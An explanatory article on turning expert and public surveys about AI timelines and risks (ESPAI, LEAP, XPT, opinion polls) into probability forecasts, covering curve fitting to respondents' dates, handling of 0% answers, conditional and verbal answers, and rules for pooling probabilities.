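# Turning correlated surveys about AI into probability forecasts

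## What surveys of AI outcomes ask, and what a forecast needs

Researchers who survey opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) ask two main kinds of question: when AI will reach some milestone, and how likely it is to cause some outcome, such as mass unemployment or human extinction. The answers are not yet forecasts, though readers often treat them as such. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times, shows why. In October 2023 its organisers questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) derives from their answers a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" (FAOL) by 2116.

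The respondents' answers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, although the two events are nearly the same. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or only a little later.

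A labour ministry might want to know the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2050. The HLMI answers put it above 50%. The FAOL answers put it between 10% and 50%, because that forecast reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116. AI Impacts questioned researchers again in December 2024, but the new answers do not settle the matter. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the two dates moved to 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suspect that differences between the two sets of questions contribute to it.

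The ministry needs a definite event, a date, one probability, and some idea of how far off that probability might be. The survey provides the event and the date, but the ministry has to work out the probability and its possible error.

### The main surveys

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is an early model of the method. In 2012 and 2013, they invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The 170 people who responded each gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. Bostrom and a colleague had collected similar estimates from 35 people at a 2011 conference.

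The mean 50% year was 2081, 41 years later than the median of 2040, because the form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean. Respondents could also tick "never", as 28 of them did for the 90% question, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both averages. They defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is an easier target than ESPAI's HLMI, so the two surveys' dates are less comparable than the shared name suggests.

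ESPAI is much larger. AI Impacts invites everyone who published at the chosen venues in the preceding year and whose address it can find, then randomly assigns different question wordings as an experiment. Half of those asked about timing are given fixed probabilities and estimate the years, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents did. The other half are given fixed years and estimate the probabilities. For HLMI in 2023, those years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Other questions require a single number. When asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

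*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design of LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists the organisers chose for their accurate record on earlier, mostly short-range, questions. Most LEAP questions concern outcomes that someone can later check. For instance, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%.

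Superforecasters also took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), alongside specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk. Participants both forecast and debated long-run risks.

National opinion polls can better represent a whole population. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) used a standing panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits through randomly selected telephone numbers and home addresses. But most pollsters ask people to choose among worded answers rather than give a probability.

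| Survey | Who answers | How many | How often | Form of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Authors at leading AI venues | 2,778 in 2023; 1,580 in the 2024 analysis | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Years for fixed probabilities, or probabilities for fixed years; single probabilities for outcomes |
| LEAP | Experts, superforecasters, US public | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | Monthly from June 2025 | Quantities at set dates; probabilities of checkable events |
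| XPT | Superforecasters, domain experts, general existential-risk experts | 88, 59 and 15 | Once, in 2022 | Probabilities by set years, with debate |
| National polls | Adults or registered voters | Often 1,000 to 2,000 | Varies by pollster | Choice among worded answers |

Some percentages in these surveys are shares of respondents, not probabilities. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, which Portfolio also covers, 17% of American adults and 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The 17% could come from a public in which everyone is nearly undecided or from one in which everyone is certain.

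LEAP's organisers asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress best matched events. The average expert answered 23%. The organisers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then reworded their report after readers objected. An expert who expects a scenario to get 23% of the votes may think it has far less than a 23% chance of getting the most votes, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to get 45% of the vote may be nearly sure that the candidate will lose.

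### Probability, odds and the cumulative curve

A probability $p$ runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −2.94 for 5%, 0 for 50% and +2.94 for 95%. Each of the three can be converted to the others, but they space values differently, which matters most for rare events.

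In the XPT, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, as Grace and colleagues report. These medians are 2.6 percentage points apart, as are 50% and 52.6%, which few people would call a disagreement. In log-odds, however, the XPT medians are −5.57 and −3.48, a gap of 2.09, while the gap between 50% and 52.6% is only 0.10. The AI experts' odds were about eight times the superforecasters', and an average of the raw percentages would mostly reflect the higher answer.

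The chance of reaching a milestone depends on the time allowed, so a forecaster needs a cumulative curve $F(t)$ rather than a single probability. The curve gives the probability that the event has happened by year $t$. It never falls, and it may level off below 100% if the event might never happen. The probability that the event happens between two years is the later value minus the earlier one. The 2023 ESPAI curve for HLMI is at 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so the probability of HLMI arriving between those years is 40%.

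The curve also shows how a forecast should age. If 2027 passes without HLMI, and nothing else has changed the forecaster's mind, the probability of HLMI by 2047 becomes

$$\frac{F(2047)-F(2027)}{1-F(2027)} = \frac{0.50-0.10}{1-0.10} \approx 0.44.$$

The 50% year alone would not have allowed this calculation. It also doesn't show how wide the curve is, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting at least two points. On its reading, surveyed experts give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

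### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if about 30% of the events to which they assign a 30% probability happen, and likewise at every other level. Checking this requires many settled questions. If HLMI arrives in 2040, that alone won't show whether the researchers who gave it a 50% chance by 2047 were calibrated. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of settled questions among the field's main weaknesses. LEAP includes shorter-range questions partly to supply some.

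Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. Someone who knows that 30% of the questions in a set usually come out "yes" can answer 30% every time and be calibrated, without knowing which events are more likely than others.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell events apart. For one question it is the squared gap between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

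$$\text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. If 30% of a large set of questions come out "yes", forecasting 30% on each averages 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A bolder forecast of 10% on every question would average 0.25, and so would a more cautious 50%. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

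The score barely distinguishes between small probabilities when the event doesn't happen. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% would score 0.00001 and the AI experts' 3% would score 0.0009. The two forecasts differ eightfold, but their scores would differ by less than a thousandth, which the result of a single ordinary question could outweigh.

### Three kinds of error

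A survey answer can be wrong for reasons specific to the respondent, shared by their group, or shared by everyone who answers. Suppose a survey asks two language-model researchers and two roboticists for the probability of some event, and that a careful judge with all the available evidence would say 30%. Suppose also that all four have read the same exaggerated reports, which add 10 points to every answer. The language-model researchers add another 8 points because their own area has moved fast, and the roboticists subtract 8 because theirs has not. Each answer also includes some individual error, from causes such as haste, rounding or mood.

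| Respondent | Best answer | Error everyone shares | Group error | Individual noise | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, first | 30 | +10 | +8 | +5 | 53% |
| Language models, second | 30 | +10 | +8 | −7 | 41% |
| Robotics, first | 30 | +10 | −8 | +4 | 36% |
| Robotics, second | 30 | +10 | −8 | −2 | 30% |

The four answers average 40%, and the individual noise in them happens to cancel exactly. It would not do so in a real sample of four, but it nearly would in a sample of thousands. Individual noise is the only one of the three errors that a larger sample alone removes. If the organisers add a thousand more language-model researchers and no roboticists, the average rises towards 48%. A balanced sample of both groups brings it back to 40%, since the group errors in this example are equal and opposite, but no sample of these people, however large or well balanced, brings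 it to 30%.

In real surveys, answers vary a lot between respondents. Grace and colleagues observe that answers to many questions differed so much that only a few could be close to the truth, but add that averages of noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate.

Different groups can also give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a question adapted from ESPAI's on extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Much of the difference is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, but they also answered more than two years later, and their question was slightly altered and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number. The comparison shows that a thousand more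 answers from the same sort of audience would be a poor guide to what researchers think, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

An error that all respondents share is the hardest to detect because no answer stands out. For example, respondents may habitually place advanced AI about 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. Müller and Bostrom warned of this tendency, and the median in their own survey was 2040, about 27 years ahead. The ESPAI results do not fit this pattern well, since the 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in the 2024 round.

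The gap between HLMI and FAOL is stronger evidence of shared error. AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered on HLMI in 2023 and the 774 who answered on FAOL should have been much alike. Individual noise cannot plausibly explain a 69-year difference between groups of that size. If the two events really are the same, respondents in at least one group shared an error of decades, and surveying more people would only have estimated the two dates more precisely. Grace and colleagues make a related point about the uncertainty band around their pooled forecast, which is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average researcher's view, not because researchers had come closer to agreement.

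### From answers to a forecast

A forecaster who starts from raw survey answers has eight things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Turn each respondent's answers into a probability or, for a milestone, a full cumulative curve. Three points do not fix a curve, so this already involves an assumption about its shape.
2. Pool the respondents, that is, combine their probabilities or curves into one.
3. Estimate how precise the pooled figure is when respondents' errors move together. The effective number of respondents, meaning the number of independent people whose average would be equally precise, can be far below the headcount.
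4. Correct for evidence that respondents share. If they hold different pieces of evidence that point the same way, the pooled probability may be too timid, and the forecaster may extremize it, moving it further from the starting probability.
5. Adjust for who answered and who did not.
6. Adjust for how the organisers worded and ordered the questions.
7. Compare earlier pooled forecasts with what happened, and consider giving more weight to respondents with better records.
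8. Reconcile the result with other surveys, after checking that they asked about the same event.

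## Turning one respondent's answers into probabilities

If a respondent gives human extinction a 5% chance, a forecaster can use that number directly, but most survey answers must first be converted into probabilities. ESPAI respondents give three points on a curve; LEAP panelists give percentiles, conditional dates or predictions about one another; and most people in opinion polls choose a phrase. Each kind of answer needs its own conversion, and each conversion adds an assumption that the respondent never stated.

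### Fitting a curve to three dates

Each respondent to an ESPAI timing question gives three pairs of a year and a probability. On the fixed-probabilities form in 2023, the median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. These are the medians of three separate questions, so perhaps nobody gave exactly this set, but they can serve as a typical respondent's answers.

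A ministry that only wants to know what respondents think about the next 20 years can read their answers directly. It needs a full curve to get a probability for 2050, because the 2023 survey didn't ask anyone about 27 years ahead. It also needs one to compare survey rounds, since "20 years ahead" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey, and to combine answers given as years with answers given as probabilities.

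Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, which start at zero and have no upper limit. Two numbers pick out one curve from the family: the shape $k$ and the scale $\theta$. The probability that the event has happened within $t$ years is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t u^{k-1}e^{-u/\theta}\,du,$$

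where the factor in front makes the total probability come to 1. Changing $\theta$ stretches or compresses the time axis. Changing $k$ alters the form of the curve: with $k=1$ the event is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it has not arrived already, while a larger $k$ makes an early arrival less likely.

A computer then searches for the values of $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise the squared gaps between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the curve's probabilities at the same dates:

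$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i-F(t_i)\bigr)^2.$$

For the typical respondent, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 come close to all three answers.

| Stated probability | Stated years ahead | Years until the curve reaches that probability | Curve's probability at the stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.9 | 10.2% |
| 50% | 20 | 20.0 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 52.8 | 88.4% |

This curve gives a 64% chance of HLMI by 2050. A straight line between the 20-year and 50-year answers gives 59%, and a line that is straight when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of time gives 67%. The respondent's answers only imply a probability between 50% and 90%. The more precise figure comes from assuming that the respondent's beliefs follow a particular kind of smooth curve.

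### Where the gamma curve fails

The typical respondent's answers happen to fit the gamma family. The scale multiplies every date by the same factor, so the ratios between the dates depend only on the shape. Once the shape matches the respondent's ratio between the 50% year and the 10% year, the 90% year is already determined, whatever the respondent said about it.

An invented respondent gives the event a 10% chance of happening within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 150 years. This person thinks the event will probably come soon but may take a very long time if it doesn't. A gamma curve through the first two points has a shape of 4.5 and reaches 90% after only 35 years. At year 150, the curve gives less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the event still hasn't happened, whereas the respondent gave a one-in-ten chance.

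Squared error barely penalises this. If someone states 90%, a curve that is too high can miss by at most 10 percentage points, which adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the total. Any gamma curve that came closer to the 150-year answer would miss the other two answers by enough to add more than that.

Tom Adamczewski found the same pattern in real answers when he reanalyzed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts. The middling fits were acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst fits, the curve matched two points exactly and missed the 10% or 90% answer, but never the 50% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the respondent's odds by 777.

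Adamczewski's alternative is to keep the gamma family but measure the misses by log loss. If $q_i$ is the curve's probability at the respondent's $i$-th date, the log loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl[p_i\log q_i+(1-p_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr].$$

Log loss penalizes a given gap more heavily near 0% or 100%, where a few percentage points can change the odds a lot. Squared error penalizes moving an answer from 90% to 99.98% almost the same as moving one from 50% to 60%, but log loss penalizes the first move about 26 times as much as the second.

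The two measures therefore give different best-fitting curves for the respondent who answered 10, 20 and 150 years. The table compares the curve through the first two points with a flatter gamma curve. "Extra log loss" is the log loss above that of a perfect match.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 150 years | Squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
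| Shape 4.5, scale 4.8 | 10% | 50% | over 99.99% | 0.010 | 1.83 |
| Shape 1, scale 50 | 18% | 33% | 95% | 0.038 | 0.11 |

The curve that discards the third answer has the lower squared error, and the one that spreads the misses over all three has the lower log loss. Neither curve represents the respondent well, since the respondent said 50% within 20 years and the flatter curve gives 33%.

Instead of fitting a gamma distribution, Adamczewski prefers to interpolate with smooth curves that pass exactly through all three points. He sees no strong argument that researchers' beliefs should follow a gamma distribution or any other particular family, so he sees no reason to override their answers. He keeps the algorithm proprietary but has published the fitted curves.

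Yet when he pooled the respondents, these choices hardly mattered. Switching from squared error to log loss left the pooled curve almost unchanged, and switching to exact-fit curves changed it only slightly more. Other standard families, such as the Weibull, also made little difference. He doesn't fully understand why the poor fits matter so little, but suggests that most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with. A forecaster who only wants the pooled curve can therefore use either gamma or exact-fit curves. Exact-fit curves are safer for analyzing individuals, such as when scoring each respondent or comparing the most cautious ones.

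### Beyond the last answer

Even curves that fit the answers exactly can differ after the last date on the form. For FAOL, the fixed-years form covered 10, 20 and 50 years, and the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 gives 0.5%, 2% and 10%, and reaches 50% after 158 years. A curve whose log-odds rise linearly with time gives 1.2%, 2% and 10%, and reaches 50% after 89 years. The two curves match the answers about equally well, but their 50% dates are 69 years apart.

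At least half of the people who filled in this form put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 10% or less, so their 50% dates come mostly from the choice of curve. For HLMI, the median answer on the fixed-years form was 50% at 40 years, the last date it covered. This is a reason to trust the pooled 50% date for HLMI (2047) more than the one for FAOL (2116), which is 43 years beyond the last date the FAOL form covered. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve family hardly matters, which is reassuring, but this only covers the families he tried.

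A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it implies that machines will certainly do every job eventually, even if the respondent thinks they may never do so.

LEAP's organisers face a similar problem with quantities, for which they usually ask panelists to give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's 25th percentile was 9%, which means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* says the organisers fit a beta distribution when the outcome has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution when it has only one. They minimise the gaps between the fitted and stated percentiles, measured in units of the quantity rather than in probability.

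Half of a panelist's probability lies outside the 25th and 75th percentiles, compared with a fifth outside ESPAI's 10% and 90% points. The organisers warn that their fitted distributions may be less reliable in the tails. The probability that AI will assist with more than half of all working hours would often come from the tail, so it would be better to ask for it directly.

### Answers of exactly 0% and 100%

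Answers of 0% and 100% are common in ESPAI. The median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of the people on the fixed-years form wrote zero. When asked for the chance that AI would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073, more than a quarter of respondents on the same form wrote 100%.

Curve fitting still works with these answers. A gamma curve is always above zero after the start, so the fit replaces the zero with a small number, as it did with the 0.5% above. But zeros cause problems for any method that uses log-odds, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. A single zero would make the average of the log-odds minus infinity, whatever the other respondents answered.

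Someone who literally means 0% should not change their mind whatever evidence appears. Few of these respondents are likely to be that certain about a technology that is changing quickly. Many are probably rounding. A person who thinks in whole percentages might write 0% for anything below 0.5%. A forecaster could replace each zero with a small positive number, but the choice of number matters a lot because the log-odds are −4.6 for 1%, −6.9 for 0.1% and −9.2 for 0.01%. Nothing in the answer favours one over another. Adamczewski considers the choice too subjective for a headline result.

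It is safest to leave zeros unchanged when averaging probabilities directly, because replacing them with 0.5% can't move the average by more than half a percentage point. If the forecaster needs log-odds, it is better to show the result for at least two replacement values than to pick one without saying so.

Software can also produce certainties that nobody stated. Ordinary computer arithmetic can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. It therefore rounds extremely high values on a fitted curve to 100% but keeps equally extreme low values above zero, which biases an average of log-odds upward.

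### Conditional answers

LEAP's organisers avoided the assumption that the event must eventually happen when they asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this if it does happen. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

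- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the probability of the event before 2100 at 80%. Given that the event happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

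For any single respondent, the chance that the event happens by year $t$ is the product of the two answers:

$$P(\text{by } t)=P(\text{before 2100})\times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before 2100}).$$

Applying this to the experts' medians gives a rough unconditional curve.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
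| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The chance by 2050 is thus about 40%, not 50%. If the probability rises at a constant rate between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. The institute's heading for this result omits the condition and gives the median forecast as 2050, about seven years earlier than the full answers imply.

Even 40% is only approximate, because the median of a set of products may not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event before 2100 at 40%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it happens by 2050, if it happens before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50% whatever the order, but each expert's own forecast for 2050 is the product of their two answers, so the median of those forecasts depends on who gave which answer.

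| | Expert with 40% | Expert with 80% | Expert with 95% | Median forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional answers, first pairing | 20% | 90% | 50% | |
| Product | 8% | 72% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Conditional answers, second pairing | 50% | 20% | 90% | |
| Product | 20% | 16% | 85.5% | 20% |

The spread is unusually wide with only three people, but the same problem arises in a panel of any size. Multiplying each panelist's two answers before pooling fixes this, but it requires the individual responses.

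The event is also not the arrival of AGI but a majority of panelists agreeing that it has arrived. Panelists might take years to agree, or agree too early. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a majority will say so by 2050 if AGI exists by then, and a 5% chance that they will say so if it doesn't. The chance of AGI itself is then

$$\frac{0.40-0.05}{0.80-0.05}\approx 47\%.$$

If the two figures are 95% and 15% instead, the result is 31%. Both sets of figures are illustrative. LEAP's answers don't include the panelists' views on how reliable the panel will be, so a forecaster can't use them to determine which correction to make.

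### Predictions about the panel

The AGI answers are probabilities, but the LEAP answers on "rapid" progress are predicted vote shares. Panelists had to predict how the panel's votes would split between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and the average expert gave "rapid" 23%.

Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the institute had reported it as a probability. A fuller account came from the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, who distinguishes three questions:

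- **Outcome:** how likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- **Verdict:** how likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- **Share:** what percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"?

The LEAP survey contained the share question, a footnote in the report described the verdict question, and the main text presented the answers as if they were about the outcome. Even a consistent expert would give a different number for each. In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not, so their answer to the verdict question is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%.

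The share question needs a different calculation. Let $p$ be the chance of rapid progress, $a$ the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and $b$ the share who would choose it otherwise. The expected share is

$$s=pa+(1-p)b.$$

An expert with $p$ = 23%, $a$ = 85% and $b$ = 20%, which are round figures close to titotal's, expects a share of 35%. That answer would also score best on average, because LEAP's organisers score single-number estimates by squared error. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, since that is the share the expert thinks most likely. The best answer therefore depends on the scoring rule, which few panelists are likely to have had in mind.

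A forecaster could try to work backwards from the predicted share $s$ to a probability $p$, using $p=(s-b)/(a-b)$. For a predicted share of 23%, the result depends almost entirely on $a$ and $b$, which come from assumptions about how the panel behaves.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
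| 85% | 5% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

These are illustrations too, and they assume that experts worked out an expected share, which some did not. One superforecaster said in a forum comment that he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did the same. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and there was no reminder at the end of what panelists were supposed to estimate. If some experts gave a share and others gave a probability, no single formula can convert their average.

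The institute corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now give the 28% for the slow scenario as a share of panelists. Its researchers still defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A question about the outcome might therefore never have an agreed answer, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the institute's question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that panelist expects the group to say.

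Both points are fair, but they only justify asking about the panel in addition to the outcome. As titotal points out, an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel could give the same answer as one who expects the panelists to choose at random. titotal recommends asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel that the organisers can score. Karger also replied that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. But a forecaster who wants the chance of rapid progress can't use the 23% and should leave it out of the pool.

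### Verbal answers

In Politico's poll of September 2026, 17% of respondents said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The remaining 37% gave other answers. To turn these results into an average probability, a forecaster has to assign a number to each phrase. The two sets of numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of what respondents meant.

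| Answer | Share of respondents | Higher reading | Lower reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 90% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 25% | 5% |
| All other answers | 37% | 2% | 0.5% |
| **Implied mean** | | **33%** | **21%** |

Almost all of the 12-point difference comes from the two middle phrases. People who chose "almost certain" contribute about 16 points to the higher mean and 15 to the lower one, because that phrase leaves little room for interpretation. "Significant" and "moderate" are much more ambiguous because they can describe how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is. One person might call a 5% chance of human extinction moderate, while another might call it enormous.

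The median is even more sensitive to the numbers. The middle respondent falls in the "moderate" group, so the median is 25% on the higher reading and 5% on the lower one. The calculation also doesn't allow for people who had no opinion. Any of them among the 37% should be excluded from the average, which would raise it.

Pollsters can avoid much of this by printing a range beside each phrase, as ESPAI's organisers do for some questions. In 2023, they asked how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Grace and colleagues report that 26% of respondents answered "very unlikely" (below 10%), 35% "unlikely" (10% to 40%), 20% "even odds" (about 40% to 60%), 15% "likely" (60% to 90%) and 5% "very likely" (above 90%).

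The mean would be 25% if everyone meant the bottom of their range, 36% if they meant the midpoint, and 47% if they meant the top. These figures correct for the rounded shares adding up to 101%. The 22-point range is still large, but the forecaster can calculate it from the answers, whereas the gap between the two readings of Politico's poll depends on the illustrative numbers someone chose.

Some verbal answers don't correspond to a probability. ESPAI's respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may cause concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which.

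A forecaster can learn slightly more from whether respondents agree with a statement. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. If every respondent took "plausible" to mean a chance of at least 10%, their mean probability could be anywhere from 3.6% to 42%.

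## Pooling many respondents into one forecast

Once every answer is a probability or a curve, the forecaster must combine hundreds or thousands of them into one. The choice of pooling rule can change the result a great deal. For example, the 2023 ESPAI answers on human extinction or disempowerment have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no rule suits every occasion, because a rule with one desirable property usually lacks another. The forecaster therefore has to choose a rule based on where the answers came from and what the pooled figure is for.

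### Four rules

Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the respondents' probabilities for one event. The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, adds them up and divides by their number:

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

The median is the middle answer once the forecaster has put them in order, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if $n$ is even. A trimmed mean drops the $k$ lowest and the $k$ highest answers and averages the rest. With the ordered answers written as $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(n)}$, it is

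$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k}p_{(i)}.$$

Dropping nobody gives the arithmetic mean, and dropping everyone but the middle one or two gives the median.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the respondents' odds together, takes the $n$-th root, and converts the result back into a probability $\hat p$:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum, so this method is the same as averaging the log-odds. It is also called logarithmic pooling.

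Suppose two respondents answer 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, and the geometric mean of those odds is the square root of 1/891, or about 1/30, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. If the first respondent says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only slightly, to 5.05%, while the probability from the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

With only two answers, the median equals the arithmetic mean and no answers can be trimmed, so this example of all four rules uses five invented respondents. They answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, and the trimmed mean drops the 0.1% and the 60%.

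| Rule | Original answers | If 60% becomes 99% | If 0.1% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.2% | 23.0% | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.7% | 8.2% | 1.0% |

The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest answer and hardly at all on how small the lowest one is. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both. Changing the highest or lowest answer doesn't affect the other two rules, as long as it remains the highest or lowest.

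### The case for averaging probabilities

The squared error of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the people in it. With $o$ standing for the outcome, as in the Brier score,

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the average individual error, and the second is the spread of the forecasts around their mean. The identity follows from writing each $p_i-o$ as $(p_i-\bar p)+(\bar p-o)$, squaring it, and averaging the squares. The cross term disappears because the gaps $p_i-\bar p$ sum to zero.

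For example, two people give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The mean forecast is 0.4 and its squared error is 0.36, which is lower by 0.04, the variance of the two forecasts. The person who said 0.6 did better than the pool, but the forecaster didn't know in advance who that would be.

This is a good reason to pool, but a weaker reason to pool by the arithmetic mean, because the geometric mean of odds has a matching guarantee under log loss. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For the same two forecasts, the geometric mean of odds is 38%, and the table shows how much lower the pool's loss is than the average individual loss.

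| Loss | Rule | Improvement if the event happens | Improvement if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Arithmetic mean | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Squared error | Geometric mean of odds | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Log loss | Arithmetic mean | 0.144 | 0.059 |
| Log loss | Geometric mean of odds | 0.092 | 0.092 |

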